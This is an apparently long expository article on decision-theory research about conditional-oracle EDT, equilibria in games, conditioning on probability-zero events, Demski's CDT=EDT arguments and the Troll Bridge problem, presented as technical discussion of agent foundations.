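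The same failure can still occur when the players' choices are random. Suppose each of the two mismatched outcomes occurs 49% of the time, both players choose High about 0.66% of the time, and both choose Low about 1.34% of the time. Each player then expects about 0.027 from either move, so neither prefers to switch. The chance of a match can shrink to zero while both players stay indifferent, and the limit is a reflective COD under which the players never match and so receive nothing. Taylor had asked whether COEDT has optimality results for games in which all players receive the same payoff. Hi-Lo is such a game, and COEDT doesn't rule out its worst possible result.

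### Outcomes of probability zero

The two theorems cover only distributions that give every outcome positive probability. For two players with two moves each, the possible distributions form a tetrahedron with one outcome certain at each corner, and the theorems apply to its interior. On the boundary, at least one outcome has probability zero, and whether a distribution is reflective depends on the deviations that lead to it.

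Most of the corners are easy to classify. A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a defector receives at least that much. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less than its security level in a dependency equilibrium. The same bound holds for COEDT players with two moves, because the move that guarantees the security level is worth at least that much in every fully mixed COD. The bound rules out one-sided defection, which gives the cooperator less than 1.

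Conversely, a corner of a two-by-two game is reflective if both players receive strictly more than their security levels. For each player's untaken move, the other player has a response that would leave the first player worse off than in the current outcome, and one can choose deviations in which both responses are typical. A corner where a player receives exactly its security level needs a separate check, which mutual defection passes and the mismatch in Hi-Lo fails.

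Participants in the 2015 workshop at Stanford arrived at nearly the same condition. In two-by-two games, their first definition of an evidential equilibrium accepts exactly the deterministic outcomes that give every player at least its security level. Apart from ties, COEDT therefore accepts the same deterministic outcomes as this definition, which the participants had rejected as too permissive.

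The discussion of *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* raised the possibility of a folk theorem for COEDT, like those for repeated games, where threats can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than its security level. It also noted that a player who deviates may be suffering a punishment or helping to punish someone else, so the worst punishment may not be available for everyone at once.

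Two moves per player are too few for this complication to matter, but three are enough. In the following game, each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: b | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Player 1: c | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

Both players have a security level of 0, but rare deviations can't sustain the outcome that gives each player 2. A player that deviates alone receives 3, so only joint deviations can punish anyone. In a joint deviation the two payoffs add up to 5, so if one player averages 2 or less, the other averages at least 3 and prefers to deviate. This holds for any agents that condition on their final moves. Agents built as chains may not even reach their security level. For example, Taylor's three-bill agent can leave with $10 when it could have guaranteed itself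 $15.

Spohn and colleagues know of no condition that is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome with probability 1 to be a dependency equilibrium. For COEDT, the edges and faces of the tetrahedron are also hard to classify, because several outcomes keep positive probability while the probabilities of the others go to zero. The players that still randomise must be indifferent, the vanishing probabilities must shrink at compatible rates, and the convex hull in Taylor's definition may admit mixtures that no single sequence supports.

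Whether the agents are reasoning sensibly also depends on what happens after a deviation. A reflective COD gives every move a conditional value, but the other players may behave absurdly in the cases that determine that value. *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* therefore expresses doubt that COEDT alone gives the right counterfactuals for reasoning about games.

### Choosing the oracle instead

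*Cooperative oracles* are another way to choose between equilibria. They are ordinary reflective oracles, without conditional queries, selected so that the players reach a good outcome. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma matches the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. A reflective oracle might yield any of these probabilities, but a cooperative oracle yields 1.

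The selection rule is based on Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. This rule would exclude nothing if it were applied to every program that could exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible would be worse off if they cooperated, so even mutual defection would count as Pareto optimal. The definition therefore counts an outcome as improvable for a player based only on the payoffs of that player and of the players on whom its strategy or payoff depends, directly or through others. The prisoners' payoffs do not depend on the jailer, so the jailer's loss no longer makes mutual defection Pareto optimal.

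The oracle can choose only among outcomes that are consistent with the players' strategies. If both players make the best causal response to each other, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Copying the other player's probability of cooperating avoids this in the prisoner's dilemma and also protects against exploitation. An opponent who always cooperates with slightly lower probability than the copier gains nothing, because both end up defecting.

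Other games need other strategies. In Chicken, a player might go straight with the same probability as its opponent, but always go straight against an opponent very likely to swerve. In the ultimatum game, a respondent might reject unfair offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them, but it first needs a standard of fairness. Nobody had found a single decision rule that produces suitable strategies across games. COEDT has a single rule, but the rule doesn't determine which of its permitted equilibria will occur.

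## What a conditional on an untaken action means, 2019

Under a reflective COD, even an action the agent never takes has a value, but in games that value can depend on which nearby CODs one uses to define it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued in October 2018 that limits like Taylor's are a natural way to define these values. He also argued that, given four assumptions, EDT and CDT then agree about every action. By January 2019 he had given up the second claim, largely because of actions with probability zero.

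### Conditional probability without division

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek calls the formula P(A and B) / P(A) the ratio analysis of conditional probability. He thinks conditional probability should be the basic notion, rather than being defined from unconditional probabilities. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that decision theory needs only the probability of each state of the world given each available act. It needs these probabilities even for acts the agent is certain not to perform.

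Karl Popper was one of the first to take conditional probability as basic. On his approach, the ordinary probability of an event is its probability given that anything at all happens. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, lists three axioms:

- P(U | U) = 1.
- If V and V′ can't both happen, the probability given U that one of them happens is P(V | U) + P(V′ | U).
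- If V is a special case of X, and X is a special case of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

When U covers every possibility, the third axiom is the ratio formula without the division. If P(X) is zero, it reduces to 0 = P(V | X) × 0, so it allows P(V | X) to be anything from 0 to 1. The axioms still constrain how conditional probabilities relate to each other. Suppose an agent is certain to take the $5, but gives itself a 90% chance of keeping the $10 if it takes the $10, and a 50% chance of spending the $10 today if it takes and keeps it. Then its probability of keeping the $10 and spending it today, given that it takes the $10, must be 45%.

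The other approach keeps the ratio but adds infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If the agent gives an infinitesimal probability ε to taking the $10 and 0.9ε to taking and keeping it, the ratio is still 0.9. The hyperreal numbers are one system that contains infinitesimals.

In 1994, Vann McGee proved that one can translate between Popper's conditional probabilities and infinitesimal probabilities, and he concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees because the translation drops infinitesimal differences that can decide a choice. Suppose one bet wins with probability 1/2 + ε and another with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent that uses infinitesimals prefers the first bet, but Popper's probabilities are real numbers, so both bets get probability 1/2.

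COEDT resembles the infinitesimal approach in this respect. If one action is slightly better at every step of a sequence of fully mixed CODs, the oracle must recommend it at every step and therefore in the limit, even if the difference shrinks to zero.

Demski at first doubted that a construction with limits was fundamental enough for a basic account of rationality. The connection between Popper's axioms and infinitesimals changed his mind, because it suggested to him that any reasonable way to condition on events of probability zero would behave like a limit, even if it didn't look like one.

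### How a limit fixes the value

Suppose a bystander may snatch the $10 from an agent that takes it. The table gives two sequences of distributions in which the agent takes the $10 less and less often. The bystander is mild in one sequence and harsh in the other.

| Chance of taking the $10 | Mild: takes and keeps it | Mild: takes and loses it | Harsh: takes and keeps it | Harsh: takes and loses it |
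|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

In every row, an agent that takes the $10 keeps it 90% of the time with the mild bystander and 10% of the time with the harsh one. The limits are therefore also 90% and 10%, so taking the $10 is worth $9 in the first sequence and $1 in the second. Both sequences approach the same distribution, in which the agent always takes the $5, so that distribution can't determine which value is right.

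The ambiguity arises when the bystander's behaviour depends on the oracle rather than on a coin flip with known odds.

The Borel paradox is an older example of the same ambiguity. A point picked at random on a globe has probability zero of lying exactly on a particular circle through both poles. If it does lie there, its distribution along the circle depends on how one approximates the circle. With ever thinner bands of even width, every part of the circle is equally likely. With ever narrower wedges between lines of longitude, points near the equator are more likely, because each wedge is widest there. Andrei Kolmogorov concluded that one cannot condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero.

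Demski accepted that infinitesimals alone don't solve the problem, because someone still has to find the distribution that gives sensible values. He saw COEDT's main contribution as a particular way of constructing one.

### Objections to the new numbers

Several readers questioned Demski's use of hyperreal numbers. Constructing them requires choosing a *free ultrafilter*, a rule for deciding which infinite sets of positions in a sequence count as "almost all" of them. Many such rules exist, so the hyperreals are not uniquely defined. According to Demski, Hájek similarly complains that many different assignments of infinitesimal probabilities represent the same conditionals. In the example of the mild bystander, 0.9ε and 0.1ε give the same result as 0.9ε² and 0.1ε².

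One reader preferred the surreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers of every size. Another replied that limits work even worse there. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … no longer approaches zero, because none of its terms is smaller than an infinitesimal ε. Halpern notes a similar problem with 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, which has no least upper bound, since 1 − ε is also greater than every term.

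The surreals replace limits with a rule that picks the simplest number in a gap, but this rule can give the wrong answer. The sums 1, 2, 5/2, 8/3, … approach the constant *e*, about 2.718, in the real numbers, but the simplest surreal number above all of them is 3. Averaging over infinitely many outcomes would also require integration, and the same reader knew of no working theory of it for the surreals and suggested using plain sequences of real numbers instead.

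Taylor's definition already does this. The objections also matter less for a finite set of programs, because expected utilities are then finite sums and, as Halpern shows, adding a single infinitesimal to the real numbers is enough. Infinitesimals can therefore describe the values under a reflective COD. But Taylor's proof that a reflective COD exists needs the real numbers, because it relies on every bounded sequence having a convergent subsequence, which is false once there are infinitesimals.

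### Trembling hands

Game theorists have used limits of this kind since the 1970s. A Nash equilibrium may depend on absurd expectations about moves nobody makes. Reinhard Selten introduced the trembling-hand equilibrium to exclude such equilibria. It gives every move at least a small probability and takes the limit as that minimum shrinks to zero.

Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But if each player has even a one-in-a-million chance of choosing A by mistake, the other player's expected payoff is at least a millionth from A and zero from B, so only the equilibrium in which both choose A remains. COEDT players also choose A, no matter how their deviations are correlated, because in a fully mixed COD, choosing A sometimes yields 1 and choosing B never does.

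Selten's definition, like Taylor's, accepts an equilibrium if a single suitable sequence leads to it, so it can still allow strange equilibria. Roger Myerson later proposed a stricter concept, the *proper equilibrium*, in which players make mistakes that lower their payoff a lot far less often than mistakes that lower it a little. Taylor's definition doesn't rank deviations by how much they lower a player's payoff.

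### When EDT and CDT agree

In *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to a series of essays, Demski recalls that in mid-2017 he began to question whether decision theory needs causality. He found that EDT does not always do what people claim it does in problems like Newcomb's.

His argument represents a decision problem as a Bayes net. This is a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows into it. One node is the agent's decision, which is a mixed strategy such as "one-box with probability 99%". Another is its action, which is the result of a random draw from that strategy. An EDT agent uses the net only as a probability distribution, while a CDT agent also treats the arrows as causes. The argument makes four assumptions:

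- *Compatibility*: the causal structure and the probabilities fit together, so both agents face the same problem.
- *Exploration*: the agent takes every action with at least some small positive probability.
- *Self-knowledge*: the agent knows its own mixed strategy.
- *Implementability*: nothing except the mixed strategy influences the action.

Let *d* be the mixed strategy, *a* an action, and *x* everything relevant that the action does not cause. To value *a*, EDT weights each possible *x* by P(x | a, d), and CDT weights it by P(x | d). Exploration ensures that P(x | a, d) is defined. Implementability means that once *d* is known, the action depends only on a random draw that is independent of *x*. The action then provides no further evidence about *x*, so the two probabilities are equal, and EDT and CDT assign *a* the same expected utility.

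In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it foresees only the mixed strategy, an agent that knows its own strategy learns nothing about the closed box from its action. Both theories then value two-boxing at £1,000 more than one-boxing. If the predictor also foresees the random draw, the prediction is linked to the action even when the strategy is known, which appears to violate implementability. Demski responds by redrawing the net with the prediction as an effect of the action, so that both theories recommend one-boxing. He argues that an agent that experimented with its action over many rounds would see the prediction change with it.

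COEDT supports exploration and self-knowledge. The two expected utilities are equal whenever every action has positive probability, however small, so they are also equal in the limit, and the agent need not explore. Demski had not proved that an agent can always find a strategy that remains best once the agent knows it, so his argument might have applied to no agents at all. Taylor's theorem proves this for finite sets of programs that always stop.

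COEDT has no bearing on compatibility. Demski defends compatibility on the grounds that it gives both theories the same problem. He admits that agents with limited computing power may hold inconsistent beliefs about causes, and that some problems may not have a reasonable causal structure.

He considers implementability the shakiest assumption, and COEDT makes it harder to defend because the oracle's shared draw influences both the agent's action and the actions of others.

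### Two distant copies of one agent

Taylor objected to implementability with a case in which two copies of a deterministic agent are far apart, have the same information and must each choose an action. An agent that is uncertain what either copy will do should still be certain that they will do the same thing. Neither action can physically influence the other, and they can't each be an effect of the other.

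If the copies play the prisoner's dilemma, EDT therefore recommends cooperating. An agent that treats the other copy's action as causally fixed should defect.

Demski replied that by causal decision theory he meant a version that uses logical rather than physical causation. An agent should think of itself as controlling its program's output wherever the program runs, including in its copy.

Taylor answered that if each copy's decision controls the other's, the arrows form a loop, and a causal model can't contain loops. She granted that this matters less for exact copies, because both decisions are the same logical fact, the output of their shared program. But decisions can be correlated without being identical, as they often are between COEDT players. Treating the shared oracle as a common cause of both decisions avoids the loop, but then something other than the mixed strategy influences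 each action, which implementability forbids.

### What an agent has to try

Learning programs explore because otherwise they might never correct a wrong prediction about an action. Demski's Scary Door problem shows how exploration can do harm.

Suppose an agent believes that doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. From outside, it can learn little about whether this is true. If the doors are safe, the agent would sometimes have good reasons to open them. An agent that opens each red door with probability 1% has a more than 99.99% chance of opening at least one of the first 1,000. It will therefore almost certainly find out whether the monsters exist, but if they do, it will destroy the universe. An agent that never opens a red door avoids this risk, but if the doors are safe, it will never get the benefits of opening them.

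This trade-off remains under COEDT. If the agent's choice to open the door is unrelated to what is behind it, then in every fully mixed COD the chance of monsters given that it opens the door equals the unconditional chance. Opening the door therefore has a well-defined value based on the agent's existing beliefs. If that value is low enough, the agent leaves the door shut and never learns whether its beliefs were right.

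In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has the world program, so it already knows everything relevant. This would be the same kind of problem as the scary-door problem if an agent could value an untaken action only by occasionally trying it. Demski credits COEDT with showing that the two differ in kind, since a COEDT agent can leave scary doors shut and still reliably take the $10.

Demski thinks that when an agent doesn't know what situation it is in, choosing a theory of counterfactuals for it is a bit like choosing its prior, the set of beliefs it starts with. Enough learning might eventually make the choice unimportant, but in the Scary Door case nobody would want the agent to learn that thoroughly, so it matters that its initial beliefs are good.

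### Agents that explore less and less

Demski suggests that a COEDT agent learns from exploration done by other agents. One can think of the fully mixed CODs as a sequence of agents that take the $5 in 10% of cases, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on. None of them is a COEDT agent, but they get ever closer to being one.

Demski describes this using *logical time*, an imagined order in which a reasoner gets access to mathematical facts. An agent that reasons about what would happen if it took an action must already have access to a case in which an agent like it takes that action. If each exploring agent comes at a finite point in logical time, the COEDT agent comes after all of them. Demski jokes that COEDT explores if a random number between 0 and 1 is below an infinitesimal. He also groups COEDT with modal UDT, which Taylor had listed as a separate approach.

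One reader of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* summarised the oracle as always right, but also required to be a limit of slightly wrong oracles. A COEDT agent therefore learns only from agents that differ from it systematically. Demski suspected that one could use this difference to make COEDT misbehave, but did not construct a case. Taylor's three-action counterexample, in which B undervalues the best action because of what A does in nearby CODs, fits the description well.

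### Sane behaviour in rare worlds

Taylor's more general criticism of her own construction was that agents may behave insanely in the rare worlds that determine an untaken action's value.

Suppose player 1 can stop and receive 1, or continue. If it continues, it receives 2 when player 2 keeps a £10 note and nothing when player 2 burns it. Player 2 cares only about having the note. Player 1 almost always stops and player 2 almost always keeps the note, but 1% of the time they deviate together, with player 1 continuing and player 2 burning the note. Each also deviates alone 0.01% of the time.

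Continuing is then worth only (0.0001 × 2) / 0.0101, or about 0.02, so the oracle must tell player 1 to stop. It must tell player 2 to keep the note. Both answers stay the same as the deviations shrink to zero, so player 1 always stops under some reflective COD. Player 1 gives up a payoff of 2 because it expects that player 2 would burn its own money for no reason if player 1 continued.

Taylor wanted conditional beliefs that exclude such behaviour. She calls an action strictly dominated if every possible world in which the agent takes it is worse for that agent than every world in which it does not. She wanted agents to take strictly dominated actions with probability zero, even conditional on any group of agents taking actions that are not strictly dominated. In the example, burning the note is strictly dominated and continuing is not, so player 2 would have to keep the note if player 1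 continued.

Game theorists usually call an action dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do. Taylor's definition is narrower. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is dominated in the usual sense but not in hers, because each player does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. Her conditions would therefore allow COEDT players to cooperate.

They would also remove the threat in Taylor's three-action counterexample, where taking 0 is strictly dominated, but would not help with the three bills, where neither A nor B has a strictly dominated choice. Taylor had not found a construction that satisfies her conditions, but thought one based on hyperreals might. She expected finding one to be harder when the players' payoffs differ, because agents might use strictly dominated actions for extortion.

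She also compared COEDT's problem with the folk theorems about repeated games, where players can enforce an outcome with the *grim trigger* strategy. They stick to an agreed pattern until someone deviates, then punish forever.

In a repeated game, however, players see a deviation before they punish it. COEDT players can move at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. Their "punishments" are only correlations in nearby CODs, so no player has to decide to carry one out.

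### Actions that experience never tests

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, looked for further support in how agents learn. He proposed that no one should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals. His example is a game of Matching Pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing, so the agent always receives 0.

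Suppose a CDT agent's counterfactuals imply that the move it did not make would have had a payoff of 1. The agent tries to choose the move it least expects itself to make, so its choices look random, and it comes to expect 1/2 from each move. An EDT agent expects 0, which is what both agents actually get. If they could also sit out for a payoff of 1/4, the CDT agent would keep playing because it expects 1/2, and it would keep getting 0, even though anyone watching could correct its estimate.

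But experience corrects an agent's beliefs only about actions it keeps taking, which Demski called the major caveat. In XOR Blackmail, an honest predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck or the recipient will pay, but not both. EDT recommends paying because it is evidence that no disaster has struck, while CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't prevent a disaster. Each agent correctly predicts the result of the action it takes but never observes the result of the other.

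Demski considered requiring that CDT agents also be limits of agents that take every action with positive probability, as in Selten's equilibrium. This would make the two theories agree in more cases, but he had no argument for the requirement. He thought XOR Blackmail was really a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance.

*CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) describes a case that exploration cannot handle. Two transparent boxes contain $100 and $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent facing both full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the $1,000, the predictor offers the real agent both full boxes. If the simulated agent takes both, the predictor leaves the $1,000 box empty for the real agent.

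A real agent that sees $1,000 in the large box can be certain that it will take only that box. Exploring doesn't change this, because the predictor also foresees when the agent will explore and leaves the large box empty then. Taking both full boxes therefore has probability zero outside the simulation.

Taylor's limits don't help either if the agent conditions on really seeing the full box. The simulated and real agents submit the same query and get the same answer, so no conditional oracle makes the real agent take both full boxes. Even a fully mixed COD gives this event probability zero, so the oracle may answer questions about it arbitrarily. The value is well defined only if the agent conditions on what its program does when shown full boxes, without assuming that the boxes are real. A policy of taking only the large box is then worth $1,000, and one of taking both is worth $100.

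Demski's solution was for the agent to consider that it might be in the simulation. Seeing a full box then no longer makes it certain of its own action. But he saw no good reason to allow this doubt only when an action would otherwise have probability zero. If the agent allows it everywhere, it chooses more like UDT, even in problems where EDT and CDT would both normally choose differently from UDT. He therefore replaced the view that EDT and CDT agree with one that included UDT as well. In a later note, he withdrew his support for that direction too, but stood by most of the specific observations.

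## The Troll Bridge problem and rival accounts of counterfactuals, 2019–2020

A COEDT agent values an untaken action by what happens in nearby CODs, where the oracle is slightly wrong. These values could mislead the agent in a decision problem that penalizes faulty reasoning. Troll Bridge is such a problem, although the agents in its original version rely on proofs instead of an oracle. Demski described it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

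### The argument against crossing

An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Wading is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and an explosion is worth −10.

In the first version, the agent relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Very few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, so crossing would almost certainly yield 10. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

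The agent follows modal UDT, which Demski prefers to call proof-based decision theory, and takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. It handles the five-and-ten problem well. PA proves directly from the world program that taking the $10 yields $10. A spurious proof that taking the $5 yields more would make the agent take the $5, which would make the theorem false, so no such proof exists if PA proves only truths.

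A simplified version of the agent is a program that crosses the bridge if PA proves that crossing gives a utility of 10, and otherwise wades. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10. PA then proves both that crossing pays 10 and that it pays −10, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
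3. PA can also verify the agent's successful search step by step, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore wades, certain that the bridge would have exploded under it.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* pointed out that Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The version above avoids the problem by making the crossing part of P, so the proof applies the theorem with no open assumptions. Another reader put the argument in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up.

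### Is the agent wrong?

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would lead to an explosion. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should at most be unsure what would happen. He doesn't object to its decision to wade, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to trust a bridge whose safety it can't prove.

Eisenstat had found the same flaw in an earlier example without a troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he calls the reasoning "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the reasoning runs from the action back to what the search must have found. CDT would cut the link from the search to the action before evaluating the action's consequences, and Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logical reasoning.

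Some readers thought the agent was reasoning correctly, because anyone who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent. One of them agreed that an onlooker could predict this way, but did not think it gave the agent a reason for its choice.

Demski used a chess example to explain his objection. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. So the player rejects a winning move. After some argument, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect bad play after a bad-looking move, but not when the move looks bad only because of the bad play expected to follow it. He was less sure that the proof-based agent's reasoning is circular in this way, and based his objection on agents that use probabilities.

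The result also seems to depend on the agent's arbitrary default of wading when it finds no useful proof. If it crossed by default, the argument would fail. Demski responds by changing the troll too, so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing on circular grounds. Demski had not checked the proof of this in detail.

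Eisenstat's example was aimed at a proposal to define counterfactuals by proof length, with an action's consequences being whatever has a short proof from the action. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to length *n*. The misleading proof that crossing leads to disaster is still short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. PA also trivially proves that crossing pays 10, because running the agent shows that it doesn't cross. But every proof of this must be longer than *n*, because the agent would have crossed if it had found one.

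*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the definition, but another of Eisenstat's counterexamples refuted it. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless builds a system on proof length, to give definite answers about impossible worlds. The system has to replace ordinary probabilities with more general numbers called valuations.

### An agent that weighs the odds

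An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a guarantee. If it thinks PA is very probably consistent, it should be willing to take the risk. Demski's second version is about such an agent, which gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and follows three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of wading is 0, it wades.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if they are equal.

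The first two rules adapt the chicken rule ("playing chicken with the universe") to probabilities, so EDT never has to condition on an action of probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross.

Suppose the agent can prove P. It is then certain that crossing gives a utility of −10, so it would never cross to maximize expected utility. It could cross only because of the first rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true, and P is therefore provable, again by Löb's theorem.

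The size of the loss makes no difference. The agent would still wade if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, however confident it was in PA. It is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so its confidence in PA doesn't affect the calculation.

Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the original poorly set up.

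Random exploration doesn't help the agent either. Demski sees exploration as the last in a series of similar rules. Under the first, an agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Under the next two, it takes any action with probability 0, or any action with probability below some small ε. Under the last, it takes each action at random with probability ε. An agent that has proved P crosses only when it explores, so if the troll blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings, P is again true.

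The argument depends on logical reasoning. A simple reinforcement learner might also stop crossing the bridge after a few bad exploratory crossings, but if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses on purpose, receives 10 and keeps crossing. An agent that respects proofs refuses to cross, regardless of what it believed at the start.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to Löb's theorem in studying agents that must preserve their own properties over time. The theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. Troll Bridge is a warning that replacing proof with probability does not remove every such obstacle.

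### A troll that tests the oracle

Taylor asked in 2018 whether COEDT has a similar weakness. She left the question open, but the definitions in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* are enough to answer it for a simple counterpart of Troll Bridge.

COEDT does not use PA, so the troll has to look for a fault in the oracle. Suppose it tests the oracle with a trivial query, asking whether a program that returns 1 with probability 3/4 is more likely to return 1 than a program that returns 1 with probability 1/4. The correct answer is yes. If the agent wades, it succeeds with probability 1/2. If it crosses, it succeeds when the oracle answers the test correctly and fails otherwise.

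Every reflective COD answers the test correctly with probability 1, so the bridge is in fact safe and crossing always succeeds. But a fully mixed COD also contains oracles that get the test wrong, and these may be the same ones that tell the agent to cross. Let ε be a small positive probability:

| Agent | Test answer | Chance of success | Probability | Probability if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
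| Wades | Right | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 0.9898 |
| Crosses | Wrong | 0 | ε | 0.01 |
| Crosses | Right | 1 | ε² | 0.0001 |
| Wades | Wrong | 1/2 | ε² | 0.0001 |

Given that the agent crosses, it succeeds with probability 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.99%. Wading succeeds half the time, so the oracle must return "wade". As ε shrinks, this answer stays the same and the distribution approaches one in which the agent always wades and the test answer is always right, so refusing to cross is reflective.

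As in Demski's version, the stakes matter little. Crossing succeeds with probability ε/(1 + ε), which falls below any positive number as ε approaches 0. Even if wading succeeded only once in a million tries, the agent would wade under some reflective COD.

Crossing is also reflective, and much more robustly so. If the probability that the agent crosses and the test answer is right is 0.99, then crossing succeeds at least 99% of the time, however the remaining 1% is divided. Every sequence of fully mixed CODs that approaches certain crossing therefore supports crossing. Refusing is supported only by sequences in which at least half of the rare crossings coincide with a wrong test answer. If these crossings were independent of wrong test answers, crossing would nearly always succeed and the oracle would have to recommend it.

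No reflective COD has the agent cross with probability strictly between 0 and 1. If one did, the success rate of crossing would be close to 1 in every nearby COD, so the oracle would have to recommend crossing every time.

So COEDT has a weaker form of the problem. It permits the agent to refuse to cross but doesn't require it, whereas Löb's theorem forces the proof-based agent to refuse. A COEDT agent that refuses still makes much the same mistake by treating crossing as a sign that its oracle is broken, which is true only in the nearby CODs. Taylor's idea of excluding strictly dominated actions from those CODs wouldn't help, because a wrong test answer is the oracle's error, not an agent's action.

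The example gives some support to Demski's view that COEDT resembles modal UDT, against Taylor's view that it is a new approach. Both can evaluate an untaken action by what happens in worlds where the agent's source of knowledge has failed, and a troll can exploit this. For modal UDT, the failure is that PA is inconsistent, and for COEDT, that the oracle is slightly wrong. Taylor acknowledged the problem of nearby oracles that are not reflective but considered it a different set of issues. However, modal UDT's refusal to cross the bridge follows from a theorem about provability, while COEDT's follows from a choice of sequence that a stricter definition might rule out.

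### Why an oracle agent can't play chicken

One reader suggested that Taylor's agent could try to keep its model of the world from giving any action probability zero by taking any action that the model ruled out. This is the chicken rule again, and Taylor replied that it is a liar sentence when the agent's probabilities come from an oracle.

An agent that acts if and only if its probability of acting is exactly zero has no consistent probability of acting. If the probability is zero, it always acts, so the probability is one. If the probability is above zero, it never acts, so the probability is zero. Randomising therefore doesn't help, although it did for the liar program with a threshold of one half.

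An oracle avoids the contradiction because a program can't ask it whether a probability is exactly zero. The closest question is whether the probability is above zero, and a reflective oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly zero. Suppose a program D follows the chicken rule by asking this question about its own action and acting if the answer is no. If D acted with any positive probability, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and D would never act. The only consistent result is that the oracle always answers yes, although the probability is exactly zero, so the chicken rule never takes effect and D never acts.

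A conditional oracle gives the same result. In a fully mixed COD, D acts with positive probability, so "yes" is the only correct answer, and it remains the answer in the limit.

If D instead asks whether its probability of acting is above 1%, the consistent result is that it acts exactly 1% of the time. If the probability were higher, the oracle's answer would stop D from acting, and if it were lower, the answer would make D act every time. The chicken rule with a positive threshold is therefore random exploration for an agent with an oracle.

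Proof-based agents can use the chicken rule because PA is incomplete and can leave statements about the agent's own action neither proved nor refuted. An oracle, however, has to answer every query, and its answers have to match how often the agent takes each action.

### Betting markets and optimism

Agents built on logical inductors were the main alternative when computing power was limited. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements, including statements about their own probabilities, and improve those probabilities over time. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on statements, and the prices are the probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading program can make unlimited profits at bounded risk, since such profits would reveal a flaw in the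 prices.

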